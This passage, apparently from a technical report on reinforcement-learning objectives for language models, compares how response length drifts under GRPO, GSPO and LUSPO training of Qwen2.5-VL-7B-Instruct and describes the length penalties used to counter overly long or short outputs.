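The clearest evidence of drift comes from a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. With the same data and settings, its responses grew longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training data made responses grow under GSPO too. LUSPO still scored higher than GSPO when both were trained on that mixture, averaging 45.9% against 43.6% over six benchmarks.

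Removing the division by length can make responses drift longer instead. In the *FlashREINFORCE* experiment that gave every token equal weight, the share of responses cut off at the length limit more than doubled. To guard against this, the LUSPO experiments applied a penalty that began shortly before the maximum length and reached 0.3 at the maximum. Luo and colleagues guarded against overly short responses by subtracting 0.5 from the reward for any response of fewer than 20 words.
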